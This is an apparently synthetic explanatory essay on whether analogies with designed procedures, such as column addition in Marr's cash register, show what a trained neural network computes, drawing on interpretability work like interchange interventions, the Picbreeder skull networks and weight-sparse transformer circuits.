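# Functional Analogy with Designed Systems as a Test of What a Trained Network Computes

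## What a functional analogy is and what it is asked to show

A functional analogy explains a system by comparing what its parts do to what the parts of a designed system do, as when we compare the heart to a pump. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks work internally, now rely heavily on such analogies. They write down a procedure that a programmer might write, match its steps to parts of a trained network, and conclude that the network carries out the procedure. This conclusion needs its own evidence because nobody designed the network part by part.

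### Marr's cash register

Much of the vocabulary for such explanations comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) uses a supermarket cash register to show what it takes to understand an information-processing machine.

Marr starts with what the register does and why. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers have expectations about bills. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall. Marr held that these rules define addition, but they don't quite. A register that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices would obey all of them, and would bill about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. (A further rule, that *n* copies of an item cost *n* times its price, excludes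 this register.) People can therefore list sensible requirements for a device and still leave open what it computes.

The designer next chooses a procedure, which consists of a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on it. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice matters because multiplication is easy in decimal and hard in Roman numerals. Several algorithms can usually do the same job in a given notation. Most cash registers use decimal digits and the school method of adding the rightmost digits, carrying a one if the sum exceeds nine, and moving left.

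Finally, an algorithm can be carried out in different materials. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in the cash register. Marr also describes a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe using the standard algorithm that never loses.

Marr called these three levels of explanation computational theory (what and why), representation and algorithm (how), and hardware implementation (in what material). He stressed that they are only loosely coupled. Somebody who knows that a machine adds does not know which algorithm it follows, and learning the algorithm would not tell them what the machine is made of. Different algorithms do tend to fail in different ways under strain, however, so failures can be evidence of which algorithm a system uses. Experiments on human perception convinced Marr and his colleague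 Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for combining the images from the two eyes, although their account of the task stayed the same.

### What a trained network consists of

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. The numbers that a layer produces are its activations, and they differ from input to input. The weights are the numbers that fix how one layer's activations determine the next layer's, and they stay put once training has ended. A typical unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming activation *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and replaces a negative result with zero:

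*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

One can picture the state of a layer with a thousand activations as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, called its activation space. A direction in that space corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the activations, which researchers compute to measure how far the state lies along that direction. They study directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reviews good evidence that networks encode many concepts along directions, as well as a fair number of cases where a single direction does not capture the concept.

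A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each position in the text, and every layer adds to those activations. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores the other positions for relevance and adds a mixture of information from the high-scoring ones. Other blocks transform the list at each position separately. Researchers call a subset of these components a circuit when they claim it is responsible for one behaviour.

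The weights come from gradient descent. Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The training program works out, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

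*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this a great many times on different examples.

This loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, whatever happens between input and output. Developers sometimes add a penalty for large weights, but that does not measure the procedure either. The internal arrangement does affect how the weights change during training, and so which solution training reaches. Still, an engineer might want a network to add by carrying, as well as to give the right sums. Carrying would then be her intended mechanism, meaning the internal procedure she wanted the network to use, but the loss would measure only whether the sums were right.

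Developers therefore understand large language models unevenly across Marr's levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) observes that the training objective is the one aspect of these systems that people understand well, because people wrote it, whereas the algorithms emerge in training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

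### Three meanings of "function"

The word "function" causes trouble here because it has three meanings, and all of them turn up in the same discussions.

In mathematics, a function is a mapping, a rule that assigns one output to each input, as addition assigns 7 to the pair (3, 4). An engineer who asks for the function of a gear usually means its contribution to something the whole machine can do. Philosophers call this a causal-role function. In a cash register, for example, the carry mechanism contributes by passing a one to the next column. A function can also be a purpose, as totalling the bill is for the register. *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions* notes that the purposes of artefacts seem to depend on the intentions of the people who design or use them. Biology has a rough counterpart in selected-effect functions, the past effects that explain why a part exists.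 In the stock example, which *Rethinking Biological Functions* repeats, hearts exist because they pumped blood, not because they made pressure waves.

One of these meanings can apply to a system when another does not. A register with a jammed carry wheel still has the purpose of totalling bills, though its input-output mapping is no longer addition. A printed table of sums has the right mapping but no mechanism for carrying. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2022) points out in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* that Marr's top level combines two of the meanings, because it covers both the input-output mapping and the usefulness of the performance.

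A functional analogy between a procedure and a network is a claim about how their parts contribute to what each can do. It belongs to functional analysis, which explains what a system can do by the simpler capacities of its parts and how they are organised. This kind of explanation works best when each part affects the rest only through a few specified inputs and outputs, a property called encapsulation. Evidence about the mapping from inputs to outputs is relevant to a functional analogy but too weak to establish it, and evidence about the network's purpose is mostly evidence about its developers.

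He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give a linguistic example that helps to place the claim a functional analogy makes among Marr's levels. We can describe what a model computes by saying that it completes sentences grammatically, and its implementation by saying that certain neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural. The level between these describes the model's procedure, in which it first locates the subject, then determines its number, then gives the verb the same number. A functional analogy makes a claim about this middle level, and the evidence for it comes from the levels on either side.

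### Why correct outputs cannot settle the matter

Consider two ways of adding whole numbers from 0 to 99:

- **Table:** return the stored answer for the pair (*x*, *y*).
- **Carrying:** add the digits of *x* and *y* from right to left, carrying where needed.

The table has 10,000 entries. If every entry is correct, the two procedures agree on every sum in the range, so no test within the range can tell them apart. A sum with larger numbers would distinguish them, since the table has no entry for it. But a tester may not know where the table ends, and a larger table would create the same problem over a wider range.

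The difference appears when someone changes the internal mechanism. Changing one entry of the table changes one answer, whereas holding the carry from the units column at zero lowers 4,500 of the 10,000 answers by ten, because the units digits sum to ten or more in that many cases.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers both of these hypotheses about how the company's model Claude adds numbers. Claude, which nobody programmed with a method of arithmetic, might have memorised large tables of sums, or it might follow the longhand method that children learn at school. The problem extends well beyond arithmetic. Barez and colleagues cite work on models whose outputs match although one uses robust features of the input and the other uses a brittle shortcut. The second model's developer may discover the shortcut only when it stops working.

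Wrong outputs are more informative than right ones about which procedure a model follows. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. A program that counted letters one by one would show no such gap, so the gap is good evidence that GPT-4 did not count that way. It is much weaker evidence of which procedure GPT-4 did follow, and a model that makes no errors on a task provides no such evidence.

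### The criterion in steps

The remedy is to compare the internals of the network and the designed system. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) sets out the general comparison that most of this work draws on. A network's weights correspond to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, its activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or a direction in activation space to a variable. Interpretability researchers have to work out which quantities the activations hold, just as someone reverse engineering a compiled program has to work out what each part of memory holds without variable names.

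They can go about it from either end. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which divides the network into components and then asks what each one does, from an approach that begins with given roles and searches for components to fill them. A test by functional analogy needs the roles in hand, wherever they came from. With column addition as the example, it runs like this:

1. **Choose a designed procedure** that would produce the behaviour. Here it is adding two-digit numbers by carrying.
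2. **Break it into parts.** The procedure computes a units digit and a carry, then uses the carry to compute the tens.
3. **Match the parts to the network.** The researcher proposes, say, that a certain direction in a certain layer holds the carry, and specifies which activations count as "carry 0" and which as "carry 1".
4. **Intervene on both.** In the procedure, set the carry to 0 while adding 27 and 35. In the network, put the matched activations into a "carry 0" state while it works on the same sum, usually by copying them from a run on another sum such as 21 + 35 (an interchange intervention).
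5. **Compare the results.** The procedure now gives 52 where it used to give 62. The researcher checks whether the network gives 52 as well, and repeats the check for many sums and for the other parts.
6. **Conclude.** If the results agree, the researcher infers that the network adds by carrying.

Weaker evidence than this is common and easy to overinterpret. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate several inferences that people tend to confuse. A researcher may be able to read the carry off the activations even though nothing later in the network depends on it. If switching off a component makes the sums go wrong, that shows the component matters, but not what it does. In the zebra finch, their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, while permanent damage to the region causes only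 a passing deficit, apparently because the sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers disable attention heads in a network, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input.

The comparison in step 5 requires the answer 52, not just any wrong answer, because almost any damage to a network produces wrong answers, while few hypotheses about its workings predict 52. Even then, parts with confirmed roles do not yet amount to a mechanism. Hu and colleagues hold that one must also establish that the roles depend on one another. For column addition, this means showing that the tens digit depends on the units digits through the carry.

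There is also disagreement about how literally to take step 6. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take it literally. They hold that a system implements a computation when its states map onto the computation's states so that matched interventions have matching results, and that whether a given mapping meets this condition is a matter of fact about the system. Chirimuuta, in *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, defends reading computational models of the brain as claims of likeness. She argues that such a model picks out similarities that depend partly on the scientist's aims and techniques, and that it can be useful without any claim that the brain literally runs the algorithm. The same choice arises for networks, and it affects how much researchers can infer. If a network is merely like the carrying procedure on the sums a researcher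 has tried, there is less reason to expect it to carry correctly on the rest.

All of these steps leave room for judgement. Researchers must pick the procedure and the level of detail at which to describe it, decide which matchings are admissible, choose the inputs, and set how much disagreement to tolerate. For a cash register, the designer's drawings would settle most of these choices. A trained network has no such drawings, because gradient descent produced its weights by adjusting them until the outputs were good. The question is therefore when agreement between a designed procedure and a trained network justifies concluding that the network carries out the procedure, and for which inputs that conclusion holds.

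## Why the comparison works for machines that people designed

An engineer's drawings of a radio show its parts and what each one is for. The tuner picks one station's signal out of everything the aerial receives, the pre-amplifier strengthens that faint signal, and the power amplifier gives it enough power to move a loudspeaker. Together these capacities explain how the radio plays a broadcast. Each capacity can be explained in the same way by the resistors, capacitors and transistors that make up the part.

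The philosopher Robert Cummins set out this pattern of explanation, functional analysis, in 1975. The investigator keeps dividing capacities into simpler ones until those that remain are unproblematic. Another philosopher, John Haugeland, used the radio example in 1978 to ask when such an explanation is possible. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, which discusses both, attributes the method's practical value to encapsulation. A pre-amplifier has a weight, gives off heat and may hum, but only the relation between its input and output voltages matters for explaining the radio. An engineer can therefore treat it as a black box and replace it with a differently built one that has the same inputs and outputs. Programmers rely on the same property when they write Python without thinking about the machine instructions.

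Haugeland noticed that well-defined parts at one level do not guarantee well-defined parts at the next. Every resistor in the radio is well behaved, but forty connected components chosen at random from the circuit board would probably do nothing that could be described briefly. The tuner is different because somebody arranged its components to have one narrow effect. Haugeland was writing about neurons in the brain, but the point also applies to artificial ones. Researchers know exactly what a single artificial neuron computes, but that does not guarantee that some group of neurons computes a carry. Haugeland also saw a circularity, because finding out whether small parts combine into larger ones requires a higher-level explanation of the system, and that explanation already assumes the larger parts.

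### Reasons to expect separable parts

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, argued in 1962 that complex systems can be expected to have separable parts even when nobody designed them. He imagined two watchmakers. One builds each watch in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever someone interrupts him. The other first builds small stable assemblies and then joins them.

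Suppose that a watch has 1,000 parts and that each attempt to add a part has a 1% chance of being interrupted. The chance of adding *n* parts without interruption is 0.99ⁿ, and doing so takes (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 attempts on average. The first watchmaker, with *n* = 1,000, needs about 2.3 million attempts per watch. The second makes 100 assemblies of ten parts each, joins them in tens into 10 larger ones, and joins those into a watch. He has 111 jobs that take about 10.6 attempts each, so he needs fewer than 1,200 attempts per watch.

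Simon inferred that evolution could produce complex organisms only through stable intermediate forms. Organisms should therefore be nearly decomposable, meaning that their subsystems interact only weakly and a scientist can study each one largely on its own. Marr made the related argument that without modules, a small improvement in one place requires many simultaneous compensating changes elsewhere, which makes the system hard to improve, whether by engineering or by natural selection.

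Neither argument applies well to gradient descent. Training has no equivalent of the half-built watch that falls apart, because all the weights are in place from the first step. Simultaneous changes are not an obstacle either, since gradient descent adjusts every weight at every step. Trained networks may still develop separable parts for other reasons.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett connected functional analysis with reverse engineering, by which he meant interpreting an existing artefact through the design considerations that must have governed its creation. In his view, Marr's three levels follow the order in which engineers make decisions, and someone who takes the finished device apart retraces those decisions. Dennett applied the method to organisms by assuming, as a first approximation, that each part does its job optimally, and then looking for departures from that. With a trained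 network, one can retrace the decisions about the architecture, the data and the loss, but nobody decided what a given direction in the fourth layer should represent.

### Chirimuuta's argument

Chirimuuta argues that Marr's levels fit a cash register well because they are the stages people go through in making such machines. A machine has levels and modules because its designers put them there, and people can understand it because they can see each part as a means to an end. Nobody designed the brain, so the claim that it is organised in the same way needs separate proof. As far as she can tell, the foundational argument for that claim is Simon's, which is itself a comparison between evolution and human manufacture.

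She considers that comparison weak because evolution reuses structures for new purposes, often without removing the old use, so parts end up with several jobs and with connections running across levels. Research on signalling inside cells has found so much interaction between pathways that tidy wiring diagrams can mislead. A computer also separates the components that process information from those that hold the machine together, whereas in the brain the processes that maintain a cell may also contribute to cognition. Dennett's first approximation could therefore be too inaccurate to be a useful starting point.

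The last part of Chirimuuta's argument is about artificial networks. The roboticist Josh Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin had defended comparing organisms with machines because modern machines, such as image-recognition networks, are no longer rigid and modular. Chirimuuta answers that this makes the comparison closer but less useful. Scientists compared brains with machines because they understood the machines. They lack that understanding of a network that organises itself in training, so likening a brain to it explains one obscure thing by another.

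Researchers who explain a trained network by analogy with column addition are in a better position than this, because the network is what they want to explain and column addition is still easy to understand. But Chirimuuta's demand for proof still applies to them, because the analogy requires the steps of column addition to match parts of the network. The line between designed and undesigned systems is also less sharp than the argument may suggest. Chirimuuta herself notes that large programs such as Microsoft Word result from years of patching.

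### How much the comparison has to assume

Richmond thinks, in *How Computation Explains*, that philosophers have asked too much of computational explanations. Researchers model traffic jams with the equations of fluid dynamics without believing that traffic is a fluid. Hospital teams borrowed methods from Formula 1 pit crews for handing patients over from surgery to intensive care, and didn't need a theory of racing cars to see why the methods worked. Richmond holds that cognitive scientists similarly borrow from computer science a formalism for describing causal structures in the brain and concepts for asking how those structures produce behaviour. Such an explanation can be good whether or not the brain meets some definition of a computer.

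This frees researchers from a hard question about definitions, but they still have to answer the question about parts. Richmond distinguishes models that only predict behaviour from models of the process behind it, and quotes a remark by Simon and Allen Newell that we do not understand a magic trick just because we can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat. Saying that a network adds by carrying describes the process, so it is wrong if nothing in the network plays the role of the carry, even if the borrowed vocabulary is useful.

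A description can leave out a great deal and still be right. In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor answers Chirimuuta's scepticism about models of the brain by pointing out that a tourist map omits most of a town but still shows correctly where the landmarks are relative to each other. Chirimuuta replied that artificial networks omit features of the brain known to matter for cognition, such as the anatomy and chemistry of neurons. This kind of dispute is easier to settle for a trained network, because researchers can record every activation and change any weight to find out whether what they left out makes a difference.

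Olah's comparison of a network's weights with a compiled program assumes more than Richmond does. He argues that nobody can understand a large program by trying all its inputs, because their number grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Programmers can still understand the program because its code is a finite description of what happens on every input, and the weights are such a description too. To understand the weights, one has to divide the activations into variables that make sense separately. Olah considers this more important than finding modules. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but he finds it terrifying to imagine one whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables.

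A compiled program, however, began as source code in which a programmer had named the variables. Olah writes that computer memory usually has a simple layout because programmers find simple layouts easier to think about and because the hardware handles them efficiently. Only the second reason has a counterpart in networks. Just as processors operate on whole bytes, the step that replaces negative values with zero operates on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to place a concept in a single neuron. Even so, many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

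Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, draw the opposite conclusion from the absence of a designer. They recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into sub-functions, assigning these to parts of the network, and rebuilding the mechanism to see whether it works. Their main example is research by Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers found neurons that respond to curves and traced their inputs back through five layers and about 50,000 weights. Detectors for simple edges feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. To rule out that the neurons were responding to particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same plan, and its curve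 detectors responded much like the trained ones.

This is strong evidence about the curve detectors, since a wrong account of how they work would be unlikely to produce a working copy, but it covers only a small part of one network. The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubts that a map of components can make a deep network much clearer when the components are so tiny, simple and numerous. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, answers that researchers can choose larger or better units than neurons. He accepts that such explanations are incomplete "mechanism sketches" that leave out the physical details, but thinks they are good enough to explain what a network does. Kästner and Crook say that decomposability comes in degrees and that only research can show how decomposable a particular network is. If they are right, researchers should measure encapsulation in each network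 before relying on a functional analogy.

### Overlapping codes and substitute parts

One obstacle is that networks can store more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, then measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which matches the concepts' actual strengths. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its strength.

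The code works well when the concepts rarely occur together, so training can favour it. But the signal for one concept depends on whether another is present, which encapsulation rules out. Rotating the activations does not remove this dependence, because a plane cannot contain three mutually perpendicular directions.

Researchers try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Rabiza describes a case in which researchers at Anthropic rewrote a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model in terms of more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But neurons may be better parts than this result suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse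 in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in a language model's position-by-position blocks give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do, and used them to trace circuits. Sparse descriptions make tracing practical, though a short list of active neurons can still include some with several functions.

Removing the pre-amplifier from a radio shows what it contributed, because the other parts carry on as before without its output. In language models, however, later components partly make up for attention heads that a researcher disables, as Hu and colleagues pointed out. A small drop in performance may therefore mean that the head did little, or that it did a great deal and another component took over. Designed systems such as aircraft also have backups, but their manuals list them. Researchers have to find a network's backups by removing components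 in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that networks with the same outputs can be organised differently. The experiment used small networks that each draw one picture. A network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input. Each neuron's activity at every position can also be drawn as a picture, so the researchers could see the network's whole organisation as well as all its outputs.

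One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A program made random changes to the networks that drew the chosen pictures, and over many generations one line of descent produced a picture of a skull. The researchers rewrote this network in layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent until it drew an effectively identical skull.

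In the evolved network, the neurons' pictures become left-right symmetric in the early layers and stay that way through the later ones, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry does not appear until the output. Varying one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the mouth, and varying another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, varying single weights distorted the picture in ways that had no evident meaning.

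Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation, and its opposite a unified factored representation. A representation is fractured when the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull, through several unconnected pieces, and entangled when things that ought to be independent affect one another. A functional analysis can assign the mouth to a part of the evolved network, but the same analysis would misdescribe the gradient-trained network, even though both draw the same mouth.

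The gradient-trained network may also have this order, but along directions that pictures of single neurons do not show. To check, the researchers looked along the directions in which the activations vary most, and also moved the weights in random directions. The gradient-trained network still looked disorderly, while the evolved one kept producing meaningful variations. It is therefore unlikely that a simple rotation would reveal the order, although a more complicated way of reading the activations still could.

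The experiment also complicates Chirimuuta's contrast, because nobody designed the evolved network part by part either. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the history of the search. Symmetrical shapes appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, and later networks inherited the machinery for them. When researchers had earlier used the same evolutionary program to reach Picbreeder images as fixed targets, they got larger networks than the originals. Separable parts can therefore arise without design, and aiming directly at a target output may be a poor way to get them, whatever the algorithm. Human taste still influenced the process, though, because visitors to Picbreeder chose what they found interesting at every step.

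It is harder to say how far this extends to language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as evidence that the model used separate mechanisms for the two sums, but a single adding mechanism that received the wrong numbers in the second case could also explain it. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, though they note that this improvement does not show whether its mechanisms had become unified.

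Later work has asked whether gradient descent can produce better-organised networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that unified representations are scarce because they are rare among all the representations that solve a given problem, so training that rewards only the solution will usually produce a different kind. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, therefore changed what training rewards. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and added a penalty to the first network's loss when the reconstruction was poor. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty pushes training towards them.

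A network trained in this way to draw a butterfly developed internal patterns that followed the butterfly's symmetry much better than those of an ordinary network. Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. With the penalty, the transformers learned to solve unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps they needed with only a standard penalty on large weights. Gradient descent therefore does not inevitably produce the disorder found in the skull network. A regular pattern is still only a better candidate for a part, and researchers have to establish separately what it contributes.

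### Training networks to have separable parts

Removing connections is a more direct way to get encapsulation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron connected to only a few others.

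They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do it with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary, or dense, models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

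In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, which selects the matching mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, so it is about as easy to describe as a radio.

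Gao and colleagues also counted the connections between a circuit's main components and the rest of the model, a rough measure of encapsulation. The quotation-mark circuit has 41 such connections and uses 9 of them. A second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, has only six main channels but 283 connections, so the description of the circuit leaves out many possible influences on those channels.

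That second circuit nevertheless led to a successful prediction. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's good performance on its own task, because the researchers predicted the error from the proposed mechanism and then found it in models they had not cut down.

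Drori (2026) showed the need for such evidence in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which repeated the work with simple English sentences. He mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Some nodes had different roles in the extracted circuit than in the complete model.

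In another test, the model had to continue sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names differed in gender. On those sentences, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender works equally well. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the complete model was right on 81% of such sentences. Drori blames the method of extracting circuits, not sparse training. He set the removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but perhaps less faithful ones. A small and readable circuit may therefore be partly a product of the search that found it.

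Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of circuits and asked whether each has a function that can be described. They deleted one weight at a time, noted where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed only if keeping the weight just where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only elsewhere restored at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and hold up on new text.

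By the strictest version of this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6% in another had a reliable description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter did. Sparse training therefore considerably increases the share of weights that can be described, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description. Some of these may have functions that a short rule about the text cannot express, or effects too small to measure reliably.

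Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Barez and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which offers a sparse model as a testbed for interpretability methods, uses a five-layer model and a collection of simple children's stories.

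People mostly use dense models, and separable parts in a model trained to have them are weak evidence that a model trained without that pressure has them too. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. In one sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. Each experiment concerns only one variable, so the results support matching that variable between the two models but don't show whether the dense model combines its variables as the sparse one does.

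## What makes a function the intended one

Suppose researchers have matched a direction in a network to the carry in column addition, and their interventions confirm the match. They now know what the direction contributes to the sums, but not whether it does what it is supposed to do. Judging that requires a standard the direction could fail to meet, and a description of what it does doesn't provide one.

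A jammed carry wheel in a cash register reliably contributes to adding the columns without any carries. Nothing in the mechanism makes this a worse capacity than addition. We call the wheel faulty because we judge it by a standard that comes from outside the mechanism.

### Three sources of a standard

The obvious source of a part's intended function is its designer. The makers of the register wanted the wheel to carry, so carrying is its function even if it has never carried. This works less well for trained networks, because their developers usually have intentions for the whole system but few for its parts. Rabiza classes deep networks as "teleofunctional mechanisms", meaning mechanisms defined by their purposes, but he also observes that their parts often take on roles the designers did not anticipate.

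Philosophers of biology needed a standard that did not depend on a designer. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander based theirs on selection history, so that a trait's "selected-effect" function is what it was selected for doing. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) gives the example of a cat's whiskers, which helped earlier cats get through tight spaces and so leave more offspring. If a cat's whiskers are numb, they still have that function but fail to perform it. The drawback of this account is that two physically identical things can differ in function. Donald Davidson imagined a Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created by a physical fluke. Because the Swampman has no evolutionary history, on this account his heart does not have the function of pumping blood.

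Cummins's functional analysis relies on causal-role functions, which need neither a designer nor a history and which researchers can establish by experiment. But the investigator chooses which capacity to explain. The heart's thumping has a function if that capacity is making noises in a stethoscope, and the jammed wheel has one if it is adding without carrying. Causal roles can provide a standard of failure only if somebody has already said which capacity the system ought to have.

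### Whether gradient descent selects

Networks have no biological ancestors, so selection history can give their parts functions only if training is a kind of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that it is, because weight settings that reduce prediction error tend to stay, much as traits that increase fitness do. On their account, the function of a setting is its role in lowering the loss. They see a crucial difference between random mutations and gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They don't think the difference matters here, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

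In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a training method that changes weights at random and keeps or rejects each change according to its effect on the loss. They showed that when the changes are very small, this method is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and its average over many runs is equivalent to gradient descent without the noise. It would be odd if the random method gave parts their functions and gradient descent, which follows the same average path, did not.

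The lack of a population is a bigger problem. Long-beaked finches become common because they outbreed short-beaked ones, whereas training changes a single network that has no competitors. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats patterns inside the network as the competitors. The random starting weights contain many patterns, and gradient descent strengthens those that reduce the error and weakens the rest.

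In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues instead that selection does not need a population. He sets three conditions: a system's features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state is about as durable as the states just before it. His main illustration is a lottery that Neander devised, in which a player has to match seven numbers between 1 and 30. On average, redrawing all seven numbers every time takes about 22 billion draws (30⁷), while keeping each match and redrawing the rest takes fewer than 80, or 204 if the numbers have to be matched in order. The player can keep and redraw numbers by erasing and rewriting them on one ticket, so neither competitors nor offspring are necessary. Arthur counts neural networks among his examples of the process.

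Durability is too weak a test of function, though. If a neuron outputs zero on every training example, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change them. Those weights may last until the end of training because they do nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein's version avoids this problem because it ties function to the effect on the loss.

Gradient descent also changes all the weights together, which seems to make it impossible to say which change was responsible for an improvement. For one small step this worry is unfounded. The change in the loss is approximately a sum with one term for each weight:

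Δ*L* ≈ −*η* · [(∂*L*/∂*w*₁)² + (∂*L*/∂*w*₂)² + …]

If the slopes for two weights are 3 and 1 and *η* is 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.10, with 0.09 from the first weight and 0.01 from the second.

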